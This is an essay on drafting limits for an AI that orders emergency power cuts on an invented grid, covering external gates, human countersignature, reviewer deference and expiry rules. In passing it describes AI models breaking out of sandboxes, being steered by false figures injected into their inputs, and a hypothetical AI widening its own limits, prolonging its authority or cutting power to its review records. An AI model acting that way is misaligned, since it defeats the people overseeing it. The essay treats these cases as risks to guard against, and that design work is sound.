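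For an AI, a list of permitted orders is safer than a list of forbidden ones. If a permitted list omits a useful order, a person can still issue it under ordinary powers, though perhaps too late, whereas a harmful order missing from a forbidden list can bind a customer before anyone notices. Prohibitions still work well as exceptions within a permitted list. For example, the AI might have power to order supply cuts in general, but not to a chemical plant on a day when its staff report that a sudden cut would be dangerous.

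### The ruling on US emergency tariffs

A permitted list gives little protection if its entries are vague. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows a US president who has declared a national emergency to "regulate" imports, among other things. In 2025 President Trump relied on that word to impose tariffs, including at least 10 per cent on goods from all trading partners. Less than a week after imposing one set of tariffs, he raised the rate on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 per cent, and the next day to 125 per cent, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

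In February 2026, the court held by six votes to three that the act does not authorize tariffs. The act lists nine verbs, including "regulate", "compel" and "prohibit", but does not mention tariffs or duties. The majority reasoned that a power to regulate something does not normally include a power to tax it, and the government could not name any statute where it did.

Three of the six justices in the majority would also require clear authorization from Congress for such a large power, even under an emergency statute. They noted that Congress had set strict limits when it delegated tariff powers in other statutes, such as a maximum rate of 15 per cent for 150 days. The other three thought that ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough to decide the case.

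The ruling concerns taxation, which the US Constitution assigns to Congress, so it would not settle a dispute about power cuts. But it shows how much can depend on one broad verb, since nine experienced judges disagreed about its meaning. A language model with authority to "manage demand" would have to decide within seconds whether that includes raising a factory's electricity price or making it run its own generators.

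The narrow reading also came too late to prevent the tariffs from taking effect. Lower courts had ruled against them but paused their decisions (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the tariffs remained in force until the Supreme Court ruled. An AI's four-hour orders would expire long before any such ruling, so the delegation instrument should itself state that the AI has only the powers listed in it and does not have any power that is in doubt.

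### Health codes in Zhengzhou

People can use even a precisely worded power for another purpose. During the pandemic, Chinese cities and provinces used phone apps to give people coloured health codes. A green code allowed entry to public places, while a red code marked someone as infected or possibly infected and barred them from public venues and transport.

In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province travelled to its capital, Zhengzhou, because they could not withdraw their savings. Many found that their health codes had turned red. Patricia Thornton describes people whose codes changed when they scanned in at an exit of the city's railway station, so they could not leave the station.

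The city's own investigation counted 1,317 depositors with red codes, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. Of these, 871 were outside the province. Two officials at the city's epidemic control centre made the decision, and two other officials and a manager at a data company carried it out. The authorities dismissed the most senior official, demoted the deputy and gave demerits to the other three.

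Zhang (2022), in *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only*, reports that national regulations issued in January 2021 already prohibited using the codes for unrelated purposes. Punishing the officials may not have ended the problem either. In Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022), nine depositors reported that their codes had turned red again in July, which a city agency blamed on a system upgrade.

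The software could have required a positive test or a record of contact with an infected person before it turned a person's code red. Officials could still have forged records, but they would have needed 1,317 of them. Similarly, the grid operator's software could require every order to cite a current reading that shows a shortage.

That check would stop cuts when there is no shortage, but it would not stop the AI from choosing a customer for the wrong reason during a real one. The best protection is to withhold information the AI does not need. If it never receives billing records or details of legal disputes, it cannot use them to decide whose power to cut.

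Checking the pattern of cuts afterwards is less reliable. Suppose the AI cuts off 24 of the 60 customers in each of 12 shortages a year. Customers would average about five cuts each. Even if the AI chose at random, about one of the 60 would be cut off nine or more times, so a customer with nine cuts may have been unlucky rather than targeted.

### The Los Angeles evacuation alert

A limit can also be lost between the person who sets it and the system that sends the message. On 9 January 2025, during the Los Angeles wildfires, county staff sent an evacuation warning about the Kenneth Fire that was meant for Calabasas, Agoura Hills and part of West Hills. It went to nearly 10 million county residents and some people in neighbouring counties, according to Los Angeles County's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025).

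Staff had selected the correct area, but the alert software did not pass the area's outline to the federal system that sends alerts, and did not warn staff that it was missing (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire*, 2025). The alert therefore went to the whole county.

The software's maker, Genasys, believes a network disruption caused the failure, but Los Angeles County (2025) told Garcia in a letter that the company could not reproduce the error. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* reports that the county's independent review of the fires did not examine the alert. The explanation therefore depends largely on the company's own account.

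Staff cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later. That was quick for people, but in the time they took to cancel, the AI in the grid example would issue six more orders.

In Los Angeles, a missing limit had the same effect as no limit. If a binding order from an AI is missing a limit, the software should instead block it. This rule could hold up a warning that people near a fire need, just because the software has lost their location. The software should therefore reject the incomplete message immediately and show staff the reason, so that they can send it again within seconds.

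Genasys has since added a safeguard that warns the user when an alert is about to go to the whole county. This helps only if a person reads the warning and stops. An AI that issues orders alone might continue despite the warning, so its software has to block the order.

The county also states in its letter that staff saw nothing wrong until the message was public. A final check should therefore examine the order as it leaves the operator, after every other program has handled it. Each order should also name its customer and the size of the cut, so that a factory can recognize an order meant for someone else. The Los Angeles message described its location too vaguely for distant residents to tell that it wasn't meant for them.

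### Powers the AI should never hold

Some powers are unsuitable for an AI even in a severe emergency, because they would let it escape the other limits or make law. The instrument should exclude them by name and block indirect ways of obtaining them.

| Power | Why people should keep it | Indirect route to block |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the AI's own limits | Every other limit would depend on the AI's restraint | The AI persuades an engineer to raise the 600 MW setting |
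| Extending its term | The AI would decide when ordinary rules return | The AI reports that a shortage is continuing after it has ended |
| Creating offences or penalties | People need to know in advance what the law punishes, and lawmakers should answer for that choice | The AI threatens to disconnect a customer that refuses an order |
| Disabling review | Nobody could find or correct the AI's mistakes | The AI cuts power to the data centre that stores its records |

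If the data centre is one of the 60 customers, the risk in an order to halve its power is easy to miss, because the order is within the size limit and serves a legitimate purpose. The operator should therefore remove from the list any customer whose power supply is needed for the AI's records, the officer's telephone or the regulator's monitoring equipment.

The AI can safely have the power to tighten its own limits. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a technical proposal for controlling high-risk AI actions, identifies "non-expanding policy changes" as a safeguard in the earlier systems it builds on. Under such a rule, the grid operator's AI could lower its ceiling from 600 MW to 500 MW if a meter failed, but only the responsible officer could restore the 600 MW ceiling. Nobody should be able to raise it above 600 MW during the emergency, because that would be a new grant of authority.

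### Enforcing the limits outside the AI

The operator could write the 600 MW ceiling into the AI's instructions. A stronger method is to put a separate program, called a gate, between the AI and the customers. Only the gate can send orders to customers, and it rejects any order that breaks a limit. The AI has no access to the gate's settings.

Instructions are weaker because the AI has to interpret them along with everything else it reads. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) points out that anyone who can influence an AI agent's inputs can steer its interpretation. A factory could claim in its status report that the ceiling is now 900 MW. The AI might believe the claim, but it would have no effect on a gate that only adds up the cuts.

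Recent models still sometimes go outside their permitted bounds, though newer versions may do so less often. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports such an improvement in an Anthropic model. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to contain a program.

An improvement of this kind does not show how often a model would exceed its authority in a control room, where the task and the safeguards would be different. It also means that behaviour can change between versions, so an operator that relies on the model to respect a limit has to retest it after every update. The gate's arithmetic stays the same when the model is updated.

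*LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a gate of this kind with five language models that could use software tools. The gate checked every proposed action against formal rules and refused an action if it could not complete the check. On a standard set of tasks, the models carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the gate and none with it. When the gate also explained its refusals, the models completed about as many tasks as they had without it.

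The gate protected less completely against deliberate attacks. In another set of tests, it reduced the success rate of direct attempts to plant malicious instructions from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. A gate can stop only what its rules forbid, so an attacker may still succeed by getting the AI to do something harmful that the rules permit.

#### How a gate checks an order

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a gate that checks the situation an action would create, instead of looking at the action alone. In its notation, s is the current state, t is the proposed action and Δ is the rule that predicts the next state:

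s′ = Δ(s, t)

A policy then classifies s′ as allowed or blocked. Suppose the grid operator's AI has already cut 590 MW and proposes cutting another 25 MW. The gate calculates a total of 615 MW, blocks the order and reports which limit the order would break. The AI can then propose 10 MW instead. If the gate allows an order, it updates the total before checking the next one.

Such checks can be simple. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used short programs that examined a proposed action and the relevant database records. These checks sometimes improved the AI's performance as well as its safety, because they blocked mistakes that would have made the task impossible to finish. A grid operator would need to confirm this in its own tests, but it should not assume that a check always makes the AI less useful.

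Some limits are difficult to enforce this way. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) points out that a check may depend on a fallible judgement and that an action's effects may be irreversible. A gate can calculate whether cuts exceed 600 MW, but a person or another AI model must judge whether a cut causes "unnecessary hardship". If an order approved by mistake cracks a glassworks' furnace, cancelling the order will not repair it. Drafters should therefore express limits as numbers and lists wherever they can.

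The operator can also narrow the limits for each emergency. *Sapien* (2026) uses a language model to write a new policy for each task before the AI agent starts work, and then checks every action against it. If a shortage affects only the northern district, the grid operator could use this method to limit orders to that district. Because a language model may write the policy badly, the responsible officer should approve it, and the policy should only be able to tighten the limits in the delegation instrument.

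*Sapien* returns each refusal to the agent instead of asking a person to deal with it. This suits a ten-minute shortage, when the officer has no time to consider every rejected order. But the gate should alert the officer after several rejections in a row, because they may mean the AI is malfunctioning or has bad data.

### A scope clause for the grid operator

The following clause combines these limits for the invented example.

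1. **Purpose.** The AI may issue a directive only to reduce the supply shortage that started the current emergency. Each directive shall cite a current reading that shows the shortage.
2. **Subject and people.** A directive may require only a temporary cut in the power that a customer on the attached list draws from the grid.
3. **Size and area.** Directives may not reduce a customer's load by more than half of its average in the hour before the emergency began. Total cuts may not exceed 600 MW, or 300 MW in any one district.
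4. **Speed.** Directives may not change the customers' combined load by more than 100 MW in any minute, including when cuts end.
5. **Cumulative burden.** No directive may last more than 4 hours, and no customer may be under directives for more than 8 hours in any 24.
6. **Reserved powers.** The AI may not change this instrument, loosen its own limits, extend its authority, create or impose a penalty, or obstruct any review of its actions.
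7. **Interpretation.** The AI has no power that this clause does not expressly grant. If a power is in doubt, the AI does not have it.
8. **Enforcement.** A separate system that the AI cannot alter shall check each directive together with all directives in force. It shall reject any directive that breaks a limit, or for which the necessary data are missing or more than one minute old.

#### An order that passes every check

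Suppose two pumping stations in different districts supply water to the same city. Each normally draws 40 MW, and its output is proportional to the power it draws. On a hot afternoon, the city needs 70 per cent of their combined output.

Two water pumping stations usually draw 80 MW between them. The AI first orders one station to cut 20 MW, which leaves the pair drawing 60 MW, or 75 per cent of their usual power. That is enough to maintain water pressure. It then orders the other station to cut 20 MW. This second order raises total cuts across the grid from 580 MW to 600 MW and is within every limit in the clause, but it leaves the stations at 50 per cent, and water pressure starts to fall at homes, hospitals and fire hydrants.

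The right to refuse a dangerous order may not help when orders are dangerous only in combination. If the AI cuts two stations to half power, each can run safely at that level, and neither may know that the AI has also cut the other.

The operator can prevent this by adding a group limit that requires the two stations together to keep at least 56 MW, which is 70 per cent of 80 MW. When the AI proposes the second 20 MW cut, the gate calculates that only 40 MW would remain and blocks it. The AI could still cut 4 MW there and the other 16 MW elsewhere.

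Group limits work only for connections that someone has identified. With sixty customers, staff could review all 1,770 pairs in advance by asking customers which public services depend on them, but they could not review every combination of 24. If staff know that several customers depend on one another but cannot quantify the danger, the instrument should require a person to approve any order that affects more than one of them.

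## Requiring a human signature

The gate that checks the AI's orders can enforce a numerical limit, but it cannot check whether a permitted order is sensible. Drafters usually fill that gap by requiring a human signature, or countersignature. The rule has to specify when people sign, how many of them sign, and what happens if nobody does. It also has to suit the number of people on duty, because people cannot properly review orders if they must approve them faster than they can read them.

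### Four forms of human approval

| Form | When the order binds | If nobody responds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before effect | After a person signs | The order never binds | Useful orders wait in a queue |
| Approval within a deadline | At once | The order ends at the deadline | The harm may come before anyone looks |
| Veto window | At once, or when the window closes | The order stands | Silence may mean agreement or an empty chair |
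| Review of a sample | At once | The order stands | Most orders get no review |

British emergency regulations, which lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, are an example of approval within a deadline.

A veto window that lets the order bind at once adds little to the grid operator's rules, because the responsible officer can already cancel any order while it is in force. A window that delays the order lets the officer cancel it before it binds, but doesn't add much time for review. If orders arrive every 25 seconds, a lone officer has 25 seconds for each, however long the window is.

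Reviewing a sample is better for finding patterns than for stopping a particular mistake. Suppose staff check 6 of the 24 orders at random and always recognize a bad one. They have a 25 per cent chance of finding a single bad order, and about a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one if three are bad.

A drafter can also require two signatures, as Hawaii's emergency agency did after a false missile alert in 2018. If each of two people misses a fifth of bad orders, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4 per cent of them. But two people who read the same explanation from the same AI are likely to make the same mistakes, and each may rely on the other to be careful. The second person should therefore see the underlying data and record a decision before learning what the AI argued or what the first person decided.

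### How many people an approval rule needs

Suppose an officer needs three minutes to review one of the AI's orders, a minute longer than a controller was assumed to need to make a decision, because the reviewer also has to follow the AI's reasoning. One officer can finish three reviews in ten minutes, so reviewing 24 orders in that time requires eight officers.

| Officers | Orders signed in 10 minutes | Power cut | Time to sign all 24 |
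|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75 MW | 72 minutes |
| 2 | 6 | 150 MW | 36 minutes |
| 4 | 12 | 300 MW | 18 minutes |
| 8 | 24 | 600 MW | 9 minutes |

With two officers on duty, the grid would get a quarter of the relief it needs, and the automatic relays might have to make up the other 450 MW.

Eight officers are enough only if the AI proposes all 24 orders at the start. If it proposes one every 25 seconds, about seven arrive in the last three minutes, too late for anyone to review them. Requiring two signatures on every order would double the staff to 16.

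A queue grows when the number of orders per minute, multiplied by the minutes each review takes, exceeds the number of officers. If each review takes three minutes, two officers can keep up with one order every two minutes, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. At one order a minute the product is 3, and they fall behind by one order every three minutes. During a shortage, with 2.4 orders a minute, the product is 7.2. An approval rule that has worked well for years of light use can therefore fail within minutes of the first real emergency.

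### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waiting for human confirmation held up some of Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car also sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could proceed, and it stayed where it was until someone answered.

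California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service, asked Waymo how many cars had stopped, for how long and why. Waymo (2026) replied that 829 cars had spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual level, staff took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

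The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself, and the rest ended when people retrieved the car. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably confused stops with cars.

Most crossings went well. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when the service was young, and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

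The city's account is harsher. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written also on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, against six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency warns that it cannot fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut in its records. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative, at a conference held by the state regulator, acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

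The power cut overloaded both the staff who approved the cars' decisions and Waymo's hotline for first responders, which people used to report the results. The queue on the hotline made the queue for approvals worse. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times. The calls took more than two and a half hours in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes.

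The grid operator could easily repeat this mistake. Every order carries the responsible officer's telephone number, so customers who want to refuse or ask about an order would call while the officer is trying to review the rest. Someone else should answer those calls and interrupt the officer only when a caller reports a danger.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden surges in requests. It can also mark an area as having lost power. Cars there then send fewer requests, because one confirmation for the area replaces many at individual junctions. This may solve the problem, but it does so by asking people less often. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders cannot tell how short of staff it was.

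The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of each fleet. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that remote assistance itself needs regulation.

The comparison with the grid is limited because Waymo's cars sent requests about their own next move and did not give orders to anyone else. Still, the case is good evidence that waiting until a human replies is not always the cautious choice, since a few dozen cars waiting at a junction can block an ambulance even though one car can wait there safely.

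### Signing one plan instead of 24 orders

The grid operator can also reduce the number of approvals by having the AI put all 24 orders into one plan, which the responsible officer reviews as a whole. The officer needs a minute to confirm the shortage, and cutting 600 MW takes at least six minutes because cuts may not exceed 100 MW a minute. That leaves at most three minutes to review the plan, or seven and a half seconds per order.

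| What the officer can check in three minutes | What the officer cannot check |
|---|---|
| Whether the plan spares the customers named at the start of the shift | Whether each customer's data are correct |
| Whether one district or industry bears most of the cuts | Whether the AI chose fairly between two similar factories |
| Whether two customers in the plan supply the same public service | What a cut would do inside a particular plant |
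| What differs from the plan used in the last shortage | Whether the AI's reason for each cut is sound |

The gate already checks the totals, so the officer should not spend time rechecking them. The AI should show the plan on one screen, with the unusual orders first.

A person reviewing a whole plan can also spot problems that don't show up in individual orders, such as cuts at both of a city's pumping stations. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society described a similar difficulty in San Francisco, where some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first, which is hard to arrange if staff treat each car separately.

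The officer should be able to strike out individual orders without rejecting the whole plan. The plan should rank substitutes so that if six customers refuse, the AI can move to the next six without asking for another approval.

### Choosing a default for each kind of order

The right form of approval depends on how easily people can undo the order and how much harm a delay would do.

| | Delay does little harm | Delay is dangerous |
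|---|---|---|
| **Easy to reverse** | One person signs before the order binds | The order binds without a signature but ends after an hour unless a person signs it |
| **Hard to reverse** | Two people sign before the order binds | Two people approve the conditions in advance, and one signs during the emergency before the order binds |

Drafters should judge reversibility from the customer's side. The operator can restore a chemical plant's power in seconds, but the plant may take two days to restart.

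Most power cuts on the invented grid are easy to reverse and dangerous to delay. The responsible officer should have three minutes to stop or change the plan, and if the officer says nothing in that time, the AI should begin the cuts. The officer confirmed the shortage a moment earlier, so a silent officer is more likely to be busy than absent, and a mistaken cut will be short.

Each order should then end after an hour unless someone reviews and signs it individually, in which case it can run for the full four hours. Two officers can review all 24 orders in 36 minutes. A lone officer who starts when the first order goes out can review 21 before they lapse, and 75 MW of demand would return when the other three ended. A 15-minute deadline would be much riskier because two officers could review at most 12 orders, so at least 300 MW of demand would return, possibly before the shortage was over.

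Orders that are hard to reverse need a different rule even when time is short. Months before an emergency, two people and the chemical plant's staff could agree on when a power cut is acceptable and how much notice the plant needs. During the shortage, one officer would only have to check that those conditions hold. If nobody checks, the order is not binding, and the AI has to find the power elsewhere. An officer could check three such orders in nine minutes while a colleague handles the plan for the other 21 orders, which would supply 525 MW.

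#### Decisions that AI companies reserve for people

The instrument should list these reserved orders by name, because nobody will have time to argue about the list during a shortage. AI companies also have to choose which decisions to reserve for people as they automate their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers are passing more and more of this research to AI agents. Senior staff still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

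It is unclear which of these decisions the companies will still leave to humans as AI improves. Anthropic is considering a requirement for human approval of "certain decisions" but has not specified them. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose a list of the decisions reserved for humans, which might include large training runs, releases and any weakening of the oversight of AI agents. They also want companies to report every case in which an AI made one of these decisions. The grid operator should disclose such a list and report such cases too, although its officers have only minutes to make decisions, while a company can take weeks.

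### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

A signature protects customers only if the person signing would refuse a bad order. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that signers always would, and cite a trial in which people's AI agents were covertly set to favour one option and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran that trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each specialist worked with a coding agent to analyse data from an invented farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end an advice programme for farms. The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible methods.

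The participants did not know that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tests the usual assumption that experts who delegate the work still make the decisions that matter, and its findings undercut that assumption. Specialists who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the AI agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

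Neither option was wrong, so the trial measured deference rather than missed errors. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. The AI did help in other ways. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, puts the share of analyses with serious flaws at 55 per cent without AI and 6 per cent with it.

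Many of the grid operator's choices are between options that may be equally defensible, such as cutting 25 MW from a brewery or from a paper mill. An officer who sees only the AI's case for the brewery will probably accept it. The signature would then show that the officer found the order acceptable, but not that the officer had independently chosen between the two.

Medical studies come closer to measuring errors, because doctors can later establish the right answer. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists made the opposite mistake, often overruling an AI tool when it was confident. The tool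 outperformed two-thirds of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their results on average.

None of these people had to review orders during a ten-minute emergency. Officers would probably defer more often when hurried, because they would have less time to form their own view, but an operator needs to measure this with its own staff. People can also be slow to act after they notice a problem. In an incident at OpenAI that Pistillo and colleagues describe, an automatic monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A four-hour grid order would have been more than half over by then.

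### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 40 such policies and concluded that people are unable to do what the policies require. He argues that the policies can do harm, because a human reviewer makes faulty algorithms look safe, which gives governments a reason to adopt them. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's maker can blame the reviewer.

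Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, before using it. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that one practical reason oversight fails is that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

His warning has become more relevant since 2021. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) observes that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules on AI in government, and thinks the idea needs much closer scrutiny.

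A defender of signatures could reply that reviewers can be useful without catching every subtle error. An officer might wrongly accept the brewery but would still stop a plan that cuts both of a city's pumping stations. A signature also gives a customer the name of someone who must explain the order. An operator that drops the signature may keep the AI, which would leave its customers with less protection than before.

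These replies justify keeping a human check, but not giving the AI more power because of it. Green's burden of proof suits the grid operator, because the operator can test its officers before any emergency. If they miss most of the bad orders in those tests, a lower ceiling or a shorter list of customers would protect people better than another signature. The instrument also needs to address the objection about blame. An officer who had seven and a half seconds per order should not be personally liable for missing a fault in one of them.

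### Making a signature mean something

#### Seeded errors

The most direct way to test whether reviewers are paying attention is to give them some intentionally wrong orders. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers already know. Pistillo and colleagues propose the same for AI companies, which would report how many deliberately flawed proposals their staff reject. They note that companies have tested their automatic monitors this way but have not published a comparable test of their human reviewers.

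The grid operator should seed errors only in drills, because in a real shortage one false order would waste three of the 20 minutes that two officers have between them. Drills are somewhat less realistic, since people are more alert when they expect a test. The errors should range from easy to spot, such as an order to a plant that is already shut, to hard, such as a pair of cuts that are harmful only together. The gate must block every seeded order, even if an officer signs it.

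A few drills give only a rough estimate of how often an officer catches errors. If an officer catches 18 of 20 seeded errors, the observed rate is 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent.

#### Stated reasons

Many approval rules require the signatory to write down a reason. This alone is weak protection, since the specialists in Anthropic's trial gave fluent reasons that they had taken from the agent. A written reason protects better if the responsible officer records it before the AI has proposed anything, for example when choosing which customers to spare at the start of a shift.

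The trial's researchers similarly suggest that an agent should ask for the user's view first or present the best case for both sides. Three minutes is too short to debate 24 orders, but for an order that needs an individual signature, the AI could show the next-best customer to cut alongside its choice, with the strongest argument for cutting that customer instead.

#### Limits on workload

The operator should base the number of individual reviews on how long each one takes. If a review takes three minutes, an officer can do three in ten minutes, and the software should offer no more than that. The software should also record how long each order was open on the officer's screen. If an officer signs 24 orders in ten minutes, the recorded times will average about 25 seconds, and an auditor can treat the orders as unreviewed.

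A surge alarm like Waymo's would also help, by calling in more staff when the queue grows beyond what the officers on duty can clear before the orders lapse. At an AI company, the gap between the workload and what staff can handle can be far larger. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's staff review about 50 records of agent activity a week, so an incident that produced 5,000 warnings would take them nearly two years at that pace. The company could presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows whether it could work fast enough.

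### Loosening approval in stages

Some regulators begin with strict approval and relax it as an AI proves itself. In October 2026 Utah approved an AI from the company Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

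| Stage | Who it covers | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 patients | Reviews the AI's prescriptions afterwards, every day |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample every week |

The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. The AI can choose only from topical treatments that people have approved beforehand, and it does not treat severe acne. By the company's figures, clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in real cases. On the grid, a 4 per cent disagreement rate would mean about one disputed order per shortage. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, questions whether the system also needs federal approval, which a state cannot waive.

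This task suits a staged approach because cases are frequent, similar and mostly independent. If none of the first 100 patients suffers a serious error, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 3 per cent. After 500 patients without a serious error, it is probably below 0.6 per cent.

The invented grid has 12 shortages a year. At 24 orders each, the AI would issue its hundredth order in the fifth shortage, after about five months, and its five-hundredth in the twenty-first, after about 21 months. But counting orders overstates the evidence that the AI is reliable, because one faulty meter or one misunderstanding can spoil all 24 orders in a shortage. If each emergency is counted once instead, a full year without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent. The operator may also have replaced the software by then.

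Strict approval at the start is also a problem. An acne patient can wait a day for a doctor, but two officers who must sign every cut in advance can deliver only 150 MW of cuts in time. The operator could begin by limiting the AI to that amount. In the first real shortages, the AI would propose six orders for the officers to sign, and the other 450 MW of cuts would come from a fixed ranked list.

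Most of the evidence for moving to the next stage would have to come from drills, past shortages and ordinary days on which the AI proposes cuts that nobody carries out. These cannot reproduce a real emergency, so the operator should relax the approval requirement only for orders that are easy to reverse, and return to the first stage after any serious error or software change. Reserved orders should need a signature at every stage.

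### A signature clause for the grid operator

The clause below describes the arrangement after the operator has completed its first stage. It assumes that two officers are on duty and that one of them is the responsible officer.

1. **Plan.** After confirming the shortage, the responsible officer has three minutes to reject the AI's plan or strike out any directive in it. If the officer does neither, the AI may issue the directives in the plan, except reserved ones.
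2. **Individual signature.** A directive ends one hour after it starts unless an officer has reviewed and signed it. A signed directive may last up to 4 hours. The AI may not reissue a directive that has lapsed for want of a signature.
3. **Reserved directives.** A directive to a customer on the reserved list binds only after an officer has confirmed that the conditions agreed with that customer are met. Two people shall approve those conditions in advance. Silence is a refusal.
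4. **Workload.** The system shall give no officer more than three individual reviews in any ten minutes, and shall record how long each review takes. Another employee shall answer calls from customers.
5. **Tests.** The operator shall hold monthly drills that include deliberately faulty directives and shall send the results to the regulator. If officers miss more than the share that the regulator allows, the AI's ceiling falls to 150 MW and every directive needs a signature before it binds.

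## Setting the expiry and the rule for renewal

An expiry date forces people to decide again whether an order still makes sense. Renewal is the weak point of most expiry dates. The US government has kept one coal-fired power station open since May 2025 by issuing seven 90-day emergency orders in a row.

### Three clocks

A delegation instrument needs separate time limits for each directive, for the AI's authority and for the declared emergency. The table adds a seven-day limit to the grid example.

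| Clock | What happens when it runs out | Length on the invented grid | What should determine the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | One customer may draw full power again | 4 hours, or 1 hour without an officer's signature | How fast the facts change |
| Authority | The AI can issue no more directives | 72 hours | How soon people can take over |
| Emergency | The declaration lapses, and any authority based on it ends | 7 days | How soon an outside body can meet and judge the evidence |

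The AI's authority can expire before the emergency ends. If a fuel shortage lasts three weeks, the AI might issue orders for the first three days while the operator calls in more staff, and people would issue them after that.

Each directive should end when the first of the three clocks runs out:

end of directive = the earliest of (start + 4 hours, end of authority, end of emergency)

No order can outlast the AI's authority, so an order issued in hour 70 ends at hour 72. Without this rule, the AI could issue 24 new orders in its last ten minutes that would bind customers for almost four hours after its authority ended. The AI still has to stagger the end times, because the limit of 100 MW a minute also applies when cuts end.

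### Choosing the lengths

#### The directive

A directive should end before the facts behind it are likely to have changed. Suppose that each hour there is a 5 per cent chance that a particular cut becomes wrong, for example because the factory has started a batch it cannot interrupt. The chance that the order is still right after h hours is then 0.95^h.

Directives that expire sooner create more work because an officer has to review each replacement. If 24 cuts are in force and each review takes three minutes, directives that last L hours need 24 × 3 / (60 × L) officers working continuously.

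| Life of a directive | Chance it is still right when it ends | Outdated orders among 24 | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 97% | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 hour | 95% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 hours | 81% | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| 12 hours | 54% | 11 | 0.1 |
| 72 hours | 2% | 23 | 0.02 |

Two officers can keep up with one-hour directives but not with half-hour ones. At 12 hours, nearly half the directives would be out of date before anyone had to look at them again. A life of one to four hours is therefore reasonable for this grid. The 5 per cent is invented, but an operator can estimate its own figure from how often customers' production reports change each day.

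#### The authority

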